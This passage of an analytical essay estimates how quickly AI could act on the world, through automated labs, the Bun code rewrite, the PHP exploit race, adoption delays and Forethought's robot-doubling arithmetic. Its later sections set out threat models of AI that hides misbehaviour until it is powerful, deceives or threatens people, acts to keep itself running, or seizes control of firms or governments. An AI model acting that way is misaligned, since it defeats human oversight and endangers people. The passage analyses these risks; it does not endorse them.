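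Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying his work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that people with prior knowledge guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. It also said in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Outsiders can't yet settle the matter because Mestre's work is unpublished.

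Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) collects other scientists' reactions. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, found the work "genuinely intriguing". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thought that such systems do grunt work very well when experts direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London credited the agent with using its own judgement, but said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

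The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves for speed. If the agents worked alone, they spotted in a day something that had taken specialists much longer, although the specialists were surely doing other things in those four years. If people steered the search towards a promising area, the 21 hours don't include the time those people had spent learning where to look. In either case, answering the remaining questions requires laboratory experiments.

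### Laboratories that run themselves

In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. This can remove much of the handling, but the physical process being studied still takes time, so the length of each round varies enormously with the subject.

Reed and colleagues gave an AI agent control of an instrument that uses a diamond to detect magnetic signals from a tiny drop of water. The agent had to calibrate the instrument from scratch and then measure the signal's frequency as precisely as possible. It ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours without supervision, about one every eight minutes. It was ready for its first proper measurement after 3.2 hours. The same preparation takes an expert about 10 hours of concentrated work, or several days with simpler automated scans.

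The best run lasted 10 minutes and measured the frequency to within about 1 hertz. After that, the apparatus limited the agent's progress. Its magnetic field and temperature drifted, which made 25 of the 34 scored measurements less precise. The agent spent most of the last five hours testing whether one of its own steps had caused the heating and magnetic changes, but the tests were inconclusive. It stopped looking for better settings and left 15 hours of its budget unused. A later check found that it had given up on one setting while the results were still improving. Better judgement would have helped with the search, but reducing the drift would have required a more stable instrument.

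Rounds of experiments take longer in biology. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that made proteins in a liquid extracted from cells. The model proposed mixtures, and the robots made them and measured how much protein each produced. R&D World reports 36,000 experiments in six months. According to Blotnick's *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement*, they took place in six rounds, so the average round included about 6,000 experiments and took about a month.

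*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the work cut the cost of making the protein by 40% and produced 27% more protein per litre. The two companies tested only one standard protein, so others may not benefit as much. Reactions of this kind typically take hours, so most of each month must have gone on other work, such as obtaining ingredients, scheduling the robots and preparing the next round. A better-organized laboratory might have saved a lot of that time, while a faster model would have saved little.

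*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a five-week search for a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. Conventional work would have taken an estimated 60 weeks. This twelvefold gain came from combining automation with scientists who used their knowledge of chemistry to correct the software's model, but the true gain could be smaller or larger because the 60 weeks is an estimate. The article also describes a shared laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University with more than 80 major instruments, which should help researchers who would otherwise wait to use one.

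Chemical reactions still set a minimum time for each step. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI agent planned 20 measurements to improve the yield of a reaction that initially took 30 minutes in the reactor. At that rate, 20 reactions in a row take at least 10 hours. A second reactor could halve that time if the experiments were all chosen in advance, but the agent was using earlier yields to choose later conditions. One of its first status reports listed no completed runs and attributed the delay to the robot.

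## How fast can plans change the world?

Once an optimizer has the knowledge it needs, it still has to act on it. A plan can reach the world through software and networks, through people and institutions, or through new machines and buildings. These routes run at very different speeds:

| Route | Examples | Usual timescale | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and networks | Rewriting a program, attacking a server | Minutes to weeks | Computing, testing, signal delay |
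| People and institutions | Passing a law, retraining nurses | Hours to decades | Learning, trust, decisions |
| New machines and buildings | A chip factory, a million robots | Months to years | Construction, energy, materials |

Many plans need more than one route. A new medicine, for example, takes software to design it, people to approve and prescribe it, and often a factory to make it.

### Rewriting half a million lines in 11 days

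Software is the fastest way for a plan to change the world because anyone can copy a finished program to the other side of the world in seconds. Writing the program used to take much longer. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash.

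Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the translation of 535,496 lines took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. If all 64 had run for the whole 11 days, they would have worked about 17,000 hours, compared with roughly 6,000 for three engineers in a year. Much of the saving in wall-clock time therefore came from doing many parts at once, day and night. Sumner could divide the job so finely because each of the 1,448 files had an exact original to follow.

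Even so, two minutes into the main run, some agents began issuing commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work. Sumner's disk was too small to give each agent its own copy of the project, so he made four copies and assigned 16 agents to each.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days, though none of it worked yet. Getting it to compile took about another 12 hours, and the remaining time went to tests, repairs and tidying up. Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which worked just as well on the Rust version. Mistakes would have been much harder to find in a project without such tests, or without an original to copy.

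The new version took longer to reach users than to write. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using it on 17 June, 34 days after Sumner accepted it into the main project. If a version written by hand had also taken 34 days to reach those users, AI would have made the rewriting 33 times as fast, but rewriting and release together only about nine times as fast.

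### The race to fix PHP

Attackers can use fast software too. In July 2026, they began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, about 90 minutes after its developers released a fix, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

Three months later, many people feared something worse. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws that could, under the right conditions, let an outsider run code on a server (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). Security researchers had used AI to turn these flaws into working attacks, and others might do the same before website owners could install the fixes.

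Some attackers started days before the patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the release. By 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. But nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organization, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers set up to be easy targets.

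Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, admits he expected a wave of break-ins. He attributes the lack of one to the secrecy that let the largest web hosts get fixes before the public release, and adds that the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

The defenders had advance notice, so this is a poor guide to what happens when both sides start together, as they nearly did with WordPress. The PHP case also isn't over, because many servers still run the old versions. Downloading a fix takes seconds, but a server's owner has to learn that it exists, check that it won't break anything and decide to install it. Defence therefore requires many people to act, while an attacker needs only one working program.

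### Waiting for people

One of the PHP flaws first came up in a 2024 security audit. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that it stayed open for so long because nobody knew how to use it in an attack and each possible repair risked causing other problems. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

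Then, in August 2026, an outside review by AI companies warned of the problem, and the fix came out about two months later. The day it came out, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Institutions can evidently act within hours when they are frightened enough, but they may take years to address a danger that looks theoretical.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the slower process in which organizations adopt those products and change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and jobs around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take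 decades as well.

They also think safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to try the next program cautiously.

Only some of these delays, such as rebuilding a factory or collecting evidence about rare accidents, are physical. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. At 200 miles a day per car, a thousand cars would need four years, and even ten thousand would need five months.

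Biology also limits how fast people learn, so a nurse can't master a new procedure sooner just because a fast-thinking AI designed it. But people choose how long approvals, contracts, committee meetings and most habits last.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that competition will make people choose differently. A company can't spend ten years reorganizing if a rival has already halved its costs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes rival states also competing to develop the military technologies that cheap robot labour would make possible. Competition seems likely to remove many delays that come from habit, but companies that move too hastily can also lose out. The driverless-taxi company Cruise had to suspend its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later gave up the business.

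Another reply is that adoption delays apply only to an AI that waits for permission. The people who attacked PHP servers didn't need anyone's approval, and neither would an AI that acted against its operators' wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies will try an AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, so they would notice bad behaviour early. These trials would catch a system that misbehaves openly, but they might miss one that behaves well until it has more power.

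An AI that ignored the rules would still need people for anything it couldn't do through a computer, and would have to hire, persuade, deceive or threaten them. That might take hours or weeks instead of the years an official programme takes, but anyone it approached could report it.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Plans that require new machines are slow to carry out today, even when nobody objects. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new AI model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. Even with a perfect robot design, a manufacturer would need years to make millions of robots, whereas an operator can run millions of copies of a model as soon as its training ends.

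Forethought nevertheless argues that physical production could eventually become very fast, because robots could build the factories that make more robots. It calls this an *industrial explosion* and expects it to begin later than the speed-up in AI research.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through cameras and microphones, advises each of them and coordinates whole factories. Forethought estimates that individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers who moved to manual jobs would double the workforce. Together, these gains would multiply today's physical output by roughly ten.

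The estimate that AI advice could raise output tenfold looks too high. The most productive firms often have better machines as well as better management, and AI advice doesn't supply the machines. Ten times the output would also take far more steel, electricity and transport than is available now. Still, an AI could greatly increase production before anyone builds a good robot.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. It is enough if a group of factories can make all of its own parts and machines, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself.

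The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at very small scales. Small objects have more surface per gram, so they can take in material faster. This is one reason bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms. Nanotechnology is the most speculative of the three stages, since nobody has built such machines for general use.

### How quickly could robots double?

If a stock of robots and factories doubles every d years, its size after t years is

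N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d),

where N₀ is the size at the start. Forethought estimates d by comparing the value K of an industry's machines and buildings with the value V that it produces in a year:

d ≈ K/V.

US manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of such capital in 2022 to produce about $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that output had been new capital, the stock would have doubled in about 2.1 years. If new machines started work as soon as they were ready, growth would compound and the doubling time would fall to about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the machines also wore out each year, the doubling time would be about 1.8 years.

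Forethought makes two larger adjustments, which bring the doubling time to a year or less. It assumes that running factories day and night would outweigh the cost of the labour the formula leaves out, and that superhuman management would make the same equipment two to four times as productive.

Its second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

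Forethought considers this estimate too optimistic, because the price assumes that the manufacturer can use existing factories. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost. Correcting for this raises the estimate to one to two years, and replacing expensive human engineers with AI lowers it to about one year.

Both methods rely on today's prices. A robot can earn $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce, and labour wouldn't stay scarce for long. The manufacturing figures also leave out most of the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on, which would have to double too. Forethought calls its work a rough note and settles on about a year, but it says "a few years" at one point in an appendix.

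Growth has been slower so far. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years, but those industries were small enough to draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which an industry that made up most of the economy could not do.

### Ten doublings

Ten doublings multiply output by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That takes ten years if output doubles every year, and ten months if it doubles every month.

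The doubling time would probably not stay constant, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost of making them halves. Halving the cost also halves the doubling time, since the same factories can then make twice as many robots a year. The effect on ten doublings is large:

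| Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Always one year | 10 years |
| One year at first, halving after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| One year at first, halving after every doubling | 2 years |
| Always one month | 10 months |

If the doubling time kept halving after every three doublings, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something must stop the acceleration before then.

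### Flies, rats and sunlight

Forethought uses biology to estimate the fastest rate at which machines might multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple a model for an industry that has to make every kind of machine. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions their population can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 14 months.

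Rats and flies, however, eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a robot economy would have to start from ore and sunlight. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a fairer comparison because it needs only light, air, water and dissolved minerals, and it can double in about two days. Physics therefore allows rapid growth from raw materials, but duckweed is very thin and light, and it makes only more duckweed.

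Lighter machinery can multiply faster if it takes less energy to make. A solar panel today takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that ran on such panels, and used all their output to make more of them, could double no faster than about every eight months. Making robots and factories as well would slow it further. To double every day, it would have to make each square metre of panel, with its share of all the other machinery, using about as much energy as it now takes to produce 60 grams of plastic. Coal or nuclear power could support faster growth for a while, but the economy would have to build those power stations too.

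The total number of robots is also limited. Forethought calculates that if robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, at 100 watts each (about the power of a human body), the planet could support 10¹⁴ of them, or around 12,000 per person. Manufacturers had made about 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Growing from that number to 10¹⁴ would take about 30 doublings, which is 30 years at one doubling a year or two and a half years at one a month. Ordinary solar panels covering all the land would supply only about half of the power needed for 10¹⁴ robots, but halving the limit removes just one doubling.

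Extending the cost trends over that range gives final doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall. The last figure is absurd, and Forethought relies instead on the biological comparisons, which suggest days or weeks. It also warns that one slow-growing kind of equipment could limit how fast everything else grows.

Forethought expects energy to run short before raw materials do. That is probably right for iron and aluminium, which are plentiful in the Earth's crust, but less clear for scarcer metals. If each robot contained one kilogram of copper, 10¹⁴ robots would need 100 billion tonnes, dozens of times as much as geologists have identified, so designers would have to replace most of it with other materials. Ten robots per person would need only about 80 million tonnes, a few years of mining at the current rate. Material supplies therefore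 do little to prevent the early doublings, although opening a new mine can take more than a decade today.

### Which outcomes need new machines?

Physical slowness protects people only from outcomes that have to wait for construction. Many don't:

| Outcome | Routes it needs |
|---|---|
| Proving a theorem or repairing faulty programs | Software |
| Stealing money or secrets, or shutting down computer systems | Software |
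| Gaining control of a company or a government | Software and people |
| Giving everyone good housing and plentiful clean energy | All three |
| Running an economy that no longer needs human workers | All three |

According to the last two rows, some of the greatest benefits and one of the greatest dangers would arrive by the slow route. An AI that wanted to keep running couldn't safely get rid of humanity while it still needed people to operate power stations and replace broken chips. Forethought points out that many ways for AI to overthrow humanity involve control of new physical infrastructure, so a slower industrial explosion would delay them.

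But an AI could take power long before that. As in Forethought's first stage, it could direct people's work without needing robots to replace them. If it controlled enough money, or a government, it could have people build and guard whatever it wanted. The delays would come from persuading and coordinating people, since construction would begin only after the AI had taken control.

Plans can also move faster if they need little new industry. A nuclear war would need no new factories because the weapons already exist. A pandemic would need little industry because a pathogen multiplies inside the people it infects. An AI willing to destroy itself wouldn't have to build replacements for human workers first.

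Some benefits, like some harms, don't require new construction. Better software can improve the output of existing factories and power grids within weeks. AI can teach anyone who has a phone, and it can find security flaws before criminals do, as it did with PHP. But a country short of hospitals or clean water needs construction. Slow construction therefore delays many large benefits, while several large harms can still happen as fast as software and people allow.

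When an outcome needs new industry, the protection this gives depends on the doubling time and how soon people react. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion takes about 13 doublings. That is about 13 years at one doubling a year, which is enough time for elections, treaties and inspections, but only about 13 months at one a month. Large factories are hard to hide, but their growth looks harmless for most of that period. When the robot industry reaches 1% of its final size, fewer than seven doublings remain.
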